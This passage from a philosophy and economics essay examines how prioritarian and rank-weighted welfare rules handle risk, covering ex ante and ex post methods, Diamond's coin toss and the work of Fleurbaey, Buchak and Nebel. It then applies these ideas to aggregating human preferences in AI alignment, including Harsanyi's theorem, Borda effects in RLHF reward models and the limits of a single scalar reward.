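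V = Σₛ pₛe(s), where e(s) = g⁻¹([g(w₁(s)) + … + g(wₙ(s))]/n)

Without risk, all three methods rank distributions by the same prioritarian sum, but under risk their rankings can differ. Let g be the square root, and suppose a fair coin toss puts two people at either (80, 20) or (20, 80), while the alternative puts both at 46 for sure. The square roots of 80 and 20 add up to 13.42, and twice the square root of 46 is 13.56, so the sure option is better ex post. It is also better under the third method, by 46 to 45. But each person's expected well-being under the coin toss is 50, and twice the square root of 50 is 14.14, so the coin toss is better ex ante.

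Tossing the coin gives each person 4 more units in expectation than choosing (46, 46), but the planner knows that the result will be worse than (46, 46) however the coin lands.

### State dominance against ex ante Pareto

*State dominance* requires a prospect to be better if its outcome is better in every state. Here it favours the sure option, while ex ante Pareto favours the coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this conflict arises for any ranking of sure distributions that satisfies Pigou–Dalton and continuity, not just the square-root rule. By Pigou–Dalton, (50, 50) is better than both (80, 20) and (20, 80), because transferring 30 units from the better-off person to the worse-off one makes them equal. By continuity, (50 − ε, 50 − ε) is also better than both if ε is small enough. State dominance therefore ranks 50 − ε for everyone above a coin toss between (80,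 20) and (20, 80). But each person's expected utility from the coin toss is 50, so ex ante Pareto ranks the coin toss higher.

This argument does not involve a sum, so it also applies to rank-weighted rules. Leximin is not continuous, but it still ranks (49, 49) above (80, 20), so it faces the same conflict. Utilitarians avoid this conflict because they do not think that equalising improves anything. For them, (80, 20) is better than (46, 46), by 100 to 92, so the coin toss is better in every state as well as for every person.

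Harsanyi's theorem already implied that a non-utilitarian planner must violate either expected utility theory or ex ante Pareto. State dominance is a much weaker requirement than expected utility theory, so a planner cannot avoid the conflict just by adopting a more permissive theory of choice. The conflict disappears if we give up the Bernoulli premise and also use g to evaluate risks to individuals, since both people are then better off with 46 for sure.

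### Diamond's coin toss

Of the three methods, only the ex ante one does not maximise an expected utility. A 1967 example by the economist Peter Diamond shows this. Ann and Bob both need the only dose of a medicine. Whoever gets it will have a well-being of 1, and the other will have 0. With the square root, giving the dose to either of them scores 1 on the ex ante rule. Tossing a coin gives each an expected well-being of ½ and scores 2√½, or about 1.41.

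So the coin toss ranks above both of the outcomes it can lead to. If the planner were maximising the expected value of some function V, the coin toss would be worth ½V(1, 0) + ½V(0, 1), an average that cannot exceed both V(1, 0) and V(0, 1). The ranking therefore violates independence, as does the ranking produced by any strictly concave g.

Diamond thought that the planner should toss the coin, because it gives Bob a fair chance. On the other two methods all three options are equally good, since each leaves one person at 1 and the other at 0. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), Fleurbaey answers that if losing a fair lottery is better for Bob than having had no chance, his well-being number should reflect that. If losing leaves him at 0.1 instead of 0, for example, the lottery ends in (1, 0.1) or (0.1, 1), and both expected-value methods rank it above the other options. Broome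 takes a similar view of fairness. The drawback is that outcomes now include the lotteries that produced them, and once we describe outcomes so finely, we can reconcile almost any pattern of choices with expected utility theory.

The ex ante rule can also make the planner postpone a decision forever. Suppose the planner tosses the coin and Ann wins. The choice is now between (1, 0) and a fresh toss, which the rule again ranks higher, so the planner never hands over the medicine. Fleurbaey notes a reply by the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who let later decisions depend on the past and compute expectations at only one relevant time.

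But holding on to old expectations can be awkward for a prioritarian. In the first example, if the planner chooses after the coin has landed, no risk remains. A planner who applies the ex ante rule afresh then picks (46, 46) over (80, 20), and would have picked it over (20, 80) if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone gets 46, although accepting the unequal distribution either way would have given each person an expected 50. The rule's main attraction was that it respects ex ante Pareto, yet applying it afresh at each choice leads to a plan that gives everyone a worse prospect. The planner can avoid this by keeping the expectations from before the toss, but that means choosing (80, 20) over (46, 46) while knowing exactly who will get 20.

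### Risks that people share

The ex post rule and the expected equally distributed equivalent both maximise an expected utility, but they differ over coin tosses like Broome's G and H. Suppose G leaves two people both at 2 or both at 1, while H leaves one at 2 and the other at 1, with the coin deciding which. Each person has the same chances in G as in H, but only G guarantees equality. The ex ante and ex post rules rank the two equally, while the expected equally distributed equivalent is 1.5 for G and about 1.46 for H.

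With the earlier numbers, the three methods compare as follows:

| | Both at 46 | (80, 20) or (20, 80) | (80, 80) or (20, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 13.56 | 13.42 | 13.42 |
| Ex ante | 13.56 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| Expected equivalent | 46 | 45 | 50 |

Fleurbaey accepts the third row because the two gambles put the planner in different positions. In the middle column, the planner already knows the final distribution, with one person at 80 and one at 20. The coin decides only who gets which, and an impartial planner can ignore that. In the last column, nobody knows what the distribution will be, but both people will end up at the same level, so they are like one person taking a risk. Each of them does better in expectation with the gamble than with 46. The ex post rule still ranks 46 above the gamble, and inequality cannot justify that ranking because there is none in either state.

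To derive the formula from these ideas, we first replace the distribution in each state with an equal one that is exactly as good. By a version of state dominance that covers ties, the new prospect is as good as the old one. Everyone now faces the same risk. If we rank such prospects by expected well-being, we have to rank all prospects by the expected value of the equivalent. Fleurbaey needs ex ante Pareto only for these shared risks.

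The equally distributed equivalent and the prioritarian sum rank sure distributions the same way, and their rankings can differ only when we take expected values. The third method therefore passes the expectational test, but the function whose expected value it takes is not a sum over people.

As a result, the correlation between people's risks matters. Suppose two people will be at 100 if they survive a hazard and at 25 if they don't, and each has an even chance of surviving. The expected equivalent is 56.25 if exactly one will die, about 59.4 if the risks are independent, and 62.5 if both will live or both will die. Removing the first hazard is therefore the most valuable, whereas under the ex post and ex ante rules removing any of the three has the same value. Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill somebody is less acceptable than one that may kill nobody.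 He concedes that it is less intuitive to prefer a risk of everyone dying to independent risks, but attributes this to a fear of catastrophes that he considers misplaced unless later generations are also at stake.

The method has a more serious cost. Compare three prospects for Ann and Bob, again with the square root:

- Both are at 50 for sure.
- Ann has an even chance of 101 or 1, and Bob is at 50 for sure.
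- Both will be at 74 or both will be at 24, with equal probability.

The second prospect gives Ann an expected 51 and doesn't affect Bob, so it seems better than the first. The first is better than the third, which gives each person an expected 49. But the third is better than the second in both states, since (101, 50) is only as good as 73.3 for everyone and (1, 50) is only as good as 16.3. If we accept state dominance, we cannot keep all three comparisons. The third method rejects the first comparison. It scores Ann's gamble at about 44.8 and so ranks it below 50 for both, although only Ann has anything at stake. If Bob were at 0 in both prospects, her gamble would be better, by 12.75 to 12.5. So under this method, whether Ann should take a risk can depend on the level of someone the choice cannot affect, who might have died long ago.

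Fleurbaey generalises the example into a theorem. Suppose we accept state dominance and also follow expected well-being whenever some group shares a risk and everyone else stays at a fixed level. Then a prospect with a higher weighted sum of people's expected well-being is always better, which rules out aversion to inequality. He calls this a serious challenge to his own approach. He replies that the worry about past generations arises only if future people might fall below them, and that a rule that favours caution in that case resembles familiar principles of sustainability. This makes the verdicts about future generations more palatable, but it does little to justify the verdict about Ann and Bob.

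### Expected rank-weighted scores

Rank-weighted rules handle shared risks more easily. If the weights add up to one, the score of a distribution is already its equally distributed equivalent, so taking expected scores satisfies state dominance and expected utility theory. It also respects people's expectations more often than a prioritarian sum does. Suppose the worse-off person has weight ¾ and the better-off person ¼, and Ann and Bob will be at (10, 40) or (30, 80) with equal probability. The expected score is 30, and weighting their expected well-being gives the same result, ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 60 = 30. The two calculations agree whenever people keep the same rank in every state. Fleurbaey proves that, given anonymity and continuity, only expected rank-weighted scores and the utilitarian sum combine state dominance with strong Pareto for all such risks. He also describes a version of leximin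 that computes the expected level at each rank and compares these expectations from the lowest rank up. It satisfies state dominance but has no real-valued score.

When chance decides who is worst off, a prioritarian rule can favor an option that gives everyone lower expected utility. In an example of Nebel's, Ann and Bob can both have a utility of 3 for sure, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 8 and the other 0. The sure option scores 3 and the coin toss scores 2, though each person's expected utility from the coin toss is 4.

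### Buchak's argument from the veil of ignorance

Buchak would not describe this coin toss as better for Ann and Bob. She thinks that people can rationally care about risk in a way that expected utility theory rules out, as those with Allais's pattern of choices do. In her *risk-weighted expected utility* theory, we list a prospect's possible levels from worst to best, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₘ, and value the prospect at

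x₁ + r(P₂)(x₂ − x₁) + … + r(Pₘ)(xₘ − xₘ₋₁)

where Pₖ is the probability of getting at least xₖ, and r is an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The person is sure of x₁, and each possible improvement on it counts according to r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is just expected well-being. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 8 or 0 is worth ¼ × 8 = 2. Ann and Bob then both prefer 3 for sure, so they agree with the planner.

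The same theory also gives an argument for rank weights. Harsanyi proposed judging distributions from behind a *veil of ignorance*, by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being each person affected. This observer faces a gamble in which people take the place of states. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) notes that a preference about inequality then corresponds mathematically to a preference about risk. An observer who maximises expected well-being ranks distributions as utilitarians do, while one who maximises the expected value of a concave function of well-being ranks them by a prioritarian sum. Buchak's observer weights levels by their rank. With r(p) = p², the distribution (50, 100, 70) is worth 50 + 4/9 × 20 + 1/9 × 30, or about 62.2, which is its score under the standard Gini weights.

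Buchak adds that the observer should have the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, because we must be able to justify the choice to each person. We are entitled to choose an option if and only if no reasonable person could reject it as too risky.

### Cat and Dan

Buchak's argument concerns distributions that are certain. Nebel asks what her planner should do when the distributions are uncertain. He assumes that everybody, including the planner, has the risk attitude r(p) = p². There are two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states. The table gives the value of each prospect to each person and the planner's valuation by three methods.

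| Prospect | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Value to Cat, Dan | Ex post | Ex ante | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The ex post method scores each state with rank weights and then applies the risk weights to those scores. It ranks C above D, although D is better for both people. Under D, Cat gets 32 or 60 instead of 32 or 56, and Dan gets 28 or 32 instead of 24 or 32, so any sensible theory of individual choice favours D. The planner goes wrong because D scores 29 or 39 depending on the state, while C scores 32 in both, and no individual bears that extra risk. A planner who took the expected score would rank D higher, by 34 to 32.

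The ex ante method applies rank weights to the values in the fourth column and ranks E above D. But D is better in each state. In state 1, one person is at 32 under either option, and the other is at 28 under D and 24 under E. In state 2, D gives Cat 4 more than E does and Dan no less. Nebel also considers a version in which the planner can find out the state for free by turning over a napkin. The planner would then choose D whichever state it is, so the ex ante method ranks choosing E without looking above looking.

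The veil of ignorance suggests a third, "veiled" method. An observer who doesn't know the state or their own identity faces four equally likely possibilities, from being Cat in state 1 to being Dan in state 2, and has no reason to deal with one kind of uncertainty before the other. The veiled method gives the four levels, from worst to best, weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. It ranks D highest, which seems right, but it also ranks F above C and E. C scores higher than F in both states, by 32 to 31, and E is better than F for both Cat and Dan. The veiled method therefore violates both state dominance and ex ante Pareto, because its weights don't depend on which levels occur together in one state or belong to one person.

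This result counts against the veil more than against rank weights. Buchak's own theory of individual choice satisfies state dominance, and her demand that we justify choices to each person sounds much like ex ante Pareto. It is therefore awkward for her that an argument based on that theory and that demand leads to a rule that satisfies neither state dominance nor ex ante Pareto. Someone who accepts rank weights for other reasons can still take expected scores and keep state dominance.

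### Why no method works for rank weights

We can see that no other method would satisfy both conditions from the case in which Rick's level reversed the ranking. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, (54, 90, 70) is better than (50, 100, 70), but (50, 100, 10) is better than (54, 90, 10). Let a coin decide whether Rick is at 70 or 10, and combine the better distributions into one prospect and the worse ones into another:

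| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First prospect | (54, 90, 70) | (50, 100, 10) |
| Second prospect | (50, 100, 70) | (54, 90, 10) |

The first prospect is better in both states. Yet in both prospects Able has an even chance of 54 or 50, Baker of 90 or 100, and Rick of 70 or 10. No attitude to risk could make anyone prefer either prospect, so ex ante Pareto ranks them equally. Nebel gives this argument against all rank-weighted rules, and it works against any ranking that violates separability.

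A parallel argument applies to individuals who violate independence, even if the planner is a utilitarian. Suppose Ann and Bob both have Allais's preferences, and money benefits them equally. Two policies both give Ann $2,400 and Bob nothing on tickets 35 to 100. On tickets 1 to 34, the first policy gives Ann $2,400, and gives Bob nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on the others. The second policy swaps these payments. Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her $2,400. Bob also prefers it, because he would rather have the larger prize when most tickets pay him nothing. But on every ticket the two policies lead to the same pair of payments, with at most the recipients exchanged, so an impartial planner must find them equally good in every state.

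For more general results of this kind, Nebel refers to work by Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato on alternatives that vary along two dimensions, such as people and states. In the same line of research, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, start from two modest conditions. One is state dominance, in a form that also counts a prospect as better if it is better in some states and equally good in the rest. The other is a weak relative of ex ante Pareto. It applies only when each person's chance of reaching any given level is at least as high in one prospect as in the other, so it takes no stand on how much risk people should accept. These conditions imply separability, by the argument just given. If we add continuity, completeness for sure distributions and the assumption that a change in one person's level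 can always offset changes in everyone else's, prospects must be ranked by the expected value of a sum

φ₁(w₁) + … + φₙ(wₙ)

with each φᵢ increasing. Impartiality makes the functions the same for everyone.

Despite the paper's title, φ need not be linear, so ex post prioritarianism has the required form. Ex post prioritarians can say that they overrule people only about how much risk to accept, and never when one prospect gives somebody better chances at every level. The expected equivalent fails this test because it distinguishes between Broome's two coin tosses, even though everyone's chances are the same in both. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is controversial for this reason.

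### Giving up expected utility

The case for the ex ante rule rests on fairness. People accept lotteries for scarce goods, and *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) mentions randomised medical trials as a policy that treats people equally before the draw and unequally after it. Trials are weak evidence that a fair chance matters in itself, because their purpose is to learn which treatment works, and medical ethics permits them only when nobody yet knows which is better. The same work cites the economist Charles Manski's observation that democratic societies usually insist on equal treatment in outcomes.

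A more promising use is to compare the opportunities of different groups. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, sort people into types, for instance by their parents' income, and treat the incomes within a type as the prospect its members face. If type s has a share qₛ of the population and an expected utility of Uₛ, social welfare is

V = −(1/θ) log(Σₛ qₛe^(−θUₛ))

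where θ > 0 measures aversion to unequal opportunity. This is the equally distributed equivalent of a Kolm–Pollak sum, applied to expectations instead of outcomes. Under further conditions, the utility of an income is its logarithm. Two societies can have the same overall incomes and differ in V, because parents' income determines children's income in one and makes no difference in the other. The basic characterisation imposes independence only on societies in which every type has the same prospects, so it leaves room for Diamond's preference.

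The choice of θ matters a great deal in practice. When Wienand and colleagues apply the formula to the United States, few comparisons between regions or birth cohorts hold for all plausible values of θ. Mobility fell substantially between the 1950s and 1960s birth cohorts, but with a low but plausible θ, welfare did not fall correspondingly.

The ex ante rule looks much worse when the uncertainty is about what will happen to everyone. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either help people at high latitudes and harm those near the equator, or do the reverse. Either outcome will be far worse than the present distribution. If nobody's expected well-being falls, the ex ante rule counts the change as harmless, even though the planner is certain to regret it.

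*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) draws the same distinction for a planner who is locating a public facility and cares only about the worst-off person. It compares the largest expected cost to any individual with the expected value of the largest cost. If two people live at opposite ends of a road and a coin flip decides which end gets the facility, each expects to travel half the road, just as if the facility stood in the middle. The first measure is therefore the same in both cases, but the second is higher under the coin flip because one person will certainly have to travel the whole road.

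### Giving up ex ante Pareto

The alternative is to overrule preferences that everyone shares before the outcome is known. Fleurbaey defends this by arguing that such preferences deserve less respect than they seem to. Suppose Ann and Bob are indifferent between getting 2 each for sure and a coin toss that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. If they knew how the coin would land, one would favour the toss and the other certainty. Their indifference depends on ignorance, and economists normally give precedence to informed preferences. The planner doesn't know who will lose either, but knows that someone will end up at 0 and would have objected if informed.

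This is a good defence in cases like the coin toss for 80 or 20, where the final distribution is certain. It doesn't support the ex post rule when people share a risk or when only one person is affected, because the planner then knows nothing that they don't. A prioritarian who relies on this defence has reason to prefer the expected equivalent, and so must accept that its rankings can depend on people the choice doesn't affect.

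Nils Holtug defends a more radical position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls factualism. On this view, a choice is better if it in fact leads to a better outcome, whatever anyone could have expected. Factualists reject ex ante Pareto's account of people's interests, because they think what matters to Ann is how well off she will actually be. The planner still has to act before the coin lands, and factualists leave that choice to a decision procedure. If the best procedure is to maximise an expected prioritarian sum, the planner will overrule Ann and Bob just as often.

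Ex ante Pareto is also less secure when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose that everyone maximises expected utility by their own beliefs and that the planner does too. If beliefs differ, respecting unanimous preferences leads to dictatorship. One might hope to avoid this by letting the planner's ranking be incomplete or intransitive. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this does not help much. In Nakamura's model, each agent gives every probability distribution p a number c(p), which is 0 for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. A prospect f is at least as good as g for the agent if, for every p,

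Eₚ[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ Eₚ[u(g)]

so the less plausible p is, the more easily f passes the comparison.

Nakamura assumes that for each person there are two outcomes that differ in value for that person alone. If the planner respects unanimity, the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the planner's c(p) must be at least each person's c(p) multiplied by that person's weight. Some distribution must have c(p) = 0 for the planner, and that distribution must also have c(p) = 0 for everyone whose weight is positive. So if Ann's single most plausible chance of rain is 60 per cent and Bob's is 61 per cent, the planner must give one of them no weight, however similar their views are otherwise.

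A planner can avoid this by using one set of probabilities to assess how good prospects are for people, as Fleurbaey does. But doing so sets aside people's own preferences, and a utilitarian who does that can no longer object to prioritarians merely for overruling unanimous preferences.

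## What this means for aggregating preferences in AI alignment

Developers who train an AI system on human judgements must decide what it should do when people disagree. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human intentions and values, often say it should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Some cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason.

### The argument for adding utilities

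The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes the boldest claim, that an AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has to put everyone's utility functions on a common scale and add them up. CEV is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The argument has three premises: every person and the AI satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory; if everyone prefers A to B, so does the AI; and for at least one pair of options, everyone prefers the same one.

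Harsanyi's theorem needs the premise that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, which follows from these three premises. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Then everyone prefers A with a small chance of C instead to B with the same small chance of D instead, so the AI does too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the AI cannot strictly prefer B to A. Swapping A and B shows that it cannot strictly prefer A either. An AI that doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities must therefore violate expected utility theory or fail to prefer some option that everyone prefers.

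The author concludes that we should not add a term for equality. On this view, equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utility functions already reflect. This is a fair objection to a prioritarian who, like Rabinowicz, applies a concave function to people's vNM utilities. But a prioritarian who also uses g to evaluate individual risks satisfies all three premises, and can agree with the author about everything except what to call the view.

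Other prioritarians have to reject a premise. Rabinowicz would reject the second, which is a form of ex ante Pareto. Someone who values fair chances would reject the first as it applies to the AI. A commenter on the post imagines one agent who wants the universe turned into paperclips and another who wants it turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither worse off than fighting would has to prefer a 50/50 lottery to either outcome, as in Diamond's coin toss, and no expected utility maximiser does that. Another commenter suggests tossing the coin first and then building an AI that maximises a sum. This gives both agents the same chances, but as the first commenter replies, the resulting AI doesn't have the preference for a lottery that the two agents agreed on.

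The theorem also leaves the weights unspecified. When a commenter raises the "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, the author replies that we can multiply its utility by a small coefficient. The theorem allows this, but we then have to choose the weights by moral judgement before adding the utilities.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also cites Harsanyi to justify weighted sums. In its framework, each response has a list of features, and person n's utility is a weighted sum of those features, with the weights given by a vector θₙ. A deployed model repeatedly chooses between two responses, and its "impact" ψ is the average difference in features between the responses it chooses and those a coin toss would choose. Person n's welfare is then θₙ · ψ. The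 possible impacts form a convex region with flat sides, so finding the model with the highest weighted sum of people's welfare is a linear optimisation problem.

The appeal to Harsanyi is weaker here than it looks, because his theorem concerns vNM utilities and supports adding the θₙ estimates only if their scale matches people's attitudes to risk. Nothing guarantees that match, since Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate θₙ from choices between pairs of sure options, assuming that people choose more consistently when more is at stake.

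### What reward models do with disagreement

Developers rarely add up individual utilities in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developers pool these choices, usually without recording who made them, and fit a reward model that gives each response a number r. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that an annotator prefers response y to response z with probability

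σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what this procedure does when annotators disagree. Under one theorem, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The theorem relies on the idealised assumptions that we know the exact share of annotators who prefer each response to each other response, and that the reward model can give each response any reward, independently of the rest.

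The proof is short. When r fits the data as well as possible, raising or lowering r(y) slightly makes no difference to the fit. This requires the model's average predicted win rate for y to equal its actual win rate, which is the Borda score:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

A Borda ranking can conflict with both utilitarian and prioritarian rules. Suppose response A is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0 to three people, and response B is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If everyone reliably picks the response that is better for them, A wins two thirds of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. But B has the higher total, 2 against 1.2. Its running totals, starting from the worst-off person, are also higher at every step (0.5, 1 and 2, against 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for A), so every rule that satisfies strong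 Pareto, anonymity and Pigou–Dalton ranks B higher. The comparisons record that two people prefer A, but not that they prefer it only slightly.

Borda scores also depend on which other responses are in the sample. If the sample contains only A and B, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer A, then A has the higher score. Adding a clumsy paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B, puts B ahead. If the three responses are equally common, and a response counts as winning half its comparisons with itself, A now scores 0.57 and B scores 0.63. No social ranking behaves like this, because how it compares two distributions cannot depend on what else is available.

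Actual training departs from the idealised theorem, sometimes in ways that make matters worse. Developers often replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which scores each response by how many others it beats by majority. A reward model must also generalise from limited data, so the rewards it gives to different responses are linked. A model that is linear in a fixed set of features can then give the lower reward to a response that every annotator prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends this failure to polynomial rewards of any bounded degree, with only three voters and two features. Such a reward model violates even weak Pareto, which utilitarians and prioritarians both accept.

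Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out, the differences in reward around such a cycle must add up to zero, so no reward fits all three majorities. Majority preference can therefore fail the ordinal test.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the result of pooling differently because their model reproduces the fitted choice probabilities instead of always picking the response with the highest reward. If the questions in training and deployment have the same distribution, everyone's average welfare is the same as if the model answered each question by copying the choice of a random annotator. In the example with three people, it would give response A two thirds of the time, for an expected total of about 1.47, which is also well short of the utilitarian optimum.

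### The information that prioritarian rules need

A prioritarian planner needs a separate utility function for each person or group, on scales that permit comparison. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. Utilitarians find the two equally good, while prioritarians prefer the first under any strictly concave g. If each annotator makes one comparison, the votes split evenly. They would also split evenly if everyone were indifferent, so the planner cannot tell from the data which situation she is in.

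Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to reveal how common each type of preference is. To see how this might work, suppose each annotator answers the same question twice. Those who are indifferent will often change their answer, and those with strong preferences rarely will.

We still have to compare utilities between people. Suppose Ann picks the response she likes better 73 per cent of the time and Bob does so 88 per cent of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model with the same noise for everyone, this means Bob has twice as much at stake, though he may just be paying more attention. We could instead rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but then someone who barely cares which response they get counts as much as someone whose health depends on it.

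Some concave rules also need a zero point. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) studies power means, which rank outcomes the same way Atkinson sums do, and assumes that every stakeholder's reward function is positive and bounded. Wojtowicz and colleagues set zero at what a person would get from random choices. People whom the model serves worse than that have negative welfare, so an Atkinson sum can't be used in their framework.

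An advantage of the logarithm is that it needs no common unit. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten adds the same constant to her term for every option, so the ranking doesn't change. Adding the logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying the utilities, and computer scientists call that product *Nash welfare*. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Mandal and Gan that, among common fairness objectives including the minimum and the generalized Gini, only Nash welfare satisfies all the natural axioms they consider for reinforcement learning with several agents. However, if the units are not comparable, we can't say that the rule favours whoever is worse off.

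A planner cannot infer whose life is going badly from people's utilities for responses, even if those utilities are fully comparable. A rich and healthy user may find a chatbot's answers useless, while a poor and sick user likes them. A rule that maximises the lowest response utility would then help the rich user.

Taking whole lives into account would simplify the problem when each response has only a small effect on anyone's life. Suppose Ann's lifetime utility is 100 and Bob's is 25, and a response changes either by at most 1 unit. If g is the square root, a gain of 1 unit counts about twice as much for Bob as for Ann. This ratio is nearly the same for every response, because g is almost straight over such a short distance. The prioritarian sum is therefore nearly a weighted sum of response utilities, with fixed weights of 1 for Ann and 2 for Bob. A rank-weighted rule also has fixed weights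 if the responses are too minor to change anyone's rank. For low-stakes responses, a prioritarian can therefore accept the weighted-sum form that alignment writers take from Harsanyi and object only to equal weights. The approximation fails when a response could change someone's life substantially, or when many small effects add up.

### Two users and three responses

When the stakes are larger, how the planner applies the rule matters a great deal. Suppose an AI system serves two users and can give three responses, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Each response affects both users, and the utilities are comparable. A planner who wants to use maximin can apply it to each response and average the lowest utilities (the ex post method), or she can average each user's utility over the whole deployment and look at the lower average (the ex ante method).

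| Policy | First user's average | Second user's average | Average of the lowest utility | Lower of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the second response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the third response | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First and second equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Maximin picks the third response if it is applied to each response separately, but alternates between the first two if it is applied to each person's average utility. Including the third response in the mix would not help. If the system gives it a fraction p of the time, the two people's averages add up to 1 − 0.2p, so the lower one is at most 0.5 − 0.1p.

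A single reward per response can express the first method. If we set each reward to the response's lowest utility, the rewards are 0, 0 and 0.4, and the expected reward ranks every policy as the planner does. Under the second method, the planner prefers alternating between the first two responses to always giving either one. No single reward per response can express this preference, because if the two rewards are r₁ and r₂, alternating has an expected reward of (r₁ + r₂)/2, which cannot be higher than both. For the same reason, no expected utility can rank Diamond's coin toss above both of its outcomes.

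If r₁ and r₂ are equal and r₃ is lower, alternation is optimal, but so is always giving the first response, which leaves the second user with nothing. In practice, RLHF also penalises the trained model for moving away from a base model. With equal rewards, the trained model gives the first two responses in the same ratio as the base model did. If the base model gave the first response nine times as often as the second, so will the trained model. The designer could correct this by raising r₂, but the reward would then depend on the base model's response frequencies as well as on the users' interests.

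No choice of weights makes a weighted sum select the third response, which is the compromise. If the users have weights a₁ and a₂, the compromise scores 0.4(a₁ + a₂). The user with the larger weight has at least half the total weight, so that user's favourite response always scores higher. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to researchers who thought that a single reward could represent several objectives as a weighted combination. It argues more generally that linear weighting restricts which solutions a system can find.

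The better method depends on the kind of decision. If the system answers thousands of small requests, alternation gives each user about half of what they want, and 0.5 is better than 0.4 for both. If it makes one irreversible decision, alternation amounts to a coin toss that leaves one user at 0, so a prioritarian has good reason to choose the third response.

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, find a similar role for randomness in a model where an algorithm draws up a shortlist and users with different tastes choose from it. An algorithm can always maximise total utility without randomising. But in some cases only a randomising algorithm makes every type of user better off than they would be with no algorithm.

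Sometimes the conflict is avoidable. If the two users send separate requests and the system can tell them apart, it can give each their favourite response, and both get a utility of 1. Personalisation can't settle a question like who should receive a donated kidney, because the same answer applies to everyone.

### Which goals a single reward can express

The result about alternation generalises. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent that acts over many steps and has several reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ, which could belong to different people. A policy π has an expected total Jᵢ(π) for each reward function, with later rewards discounted, and a goal ranks policies by these totals. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can give the same ranking of all policies only if some weighted sum w₁R₁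 + … + wₖRₖ does. No such reward can represent maximin unless one reward function has the lowest total under every policy. The same is true of taking the reward functions in a fixed order of importance, except in similarly trivial cases.

As Skalse and Abate note, this is an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem, with policies in place of prospects. It does not follow from his theorem, because there may be infinitely many possible histories and the agent's policies can't produce every probability distribution over them.

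Requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly is demanding. If we require only that a given policy be optimal, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate defend the stronger requirement because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. This seems right for language models, where nobody expects to find the best possible policy.

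The ex post method also has a problem when rewards accumulate. Suppose a planner scores final totals by giving weight ⅔ to the worse-off user and ⅓ to the better-off one, and the totals so far are 10 and 4. Giving one more unit to the second user adds ⅔ to the score, and giving it to the first adds ⅓. If the totals were 4 and 10, these amounts would be swapped. A reward that depends only on the action can't capture this. But if we include the running totals in the state, we can reward the agent at each step for the change in the score, and without discounting these changes add up to the final score. This works for the expected value of any function of the final totals, but not for the ex ante method, because that depends on averages over everything that could have happened, which the running totals don't include.

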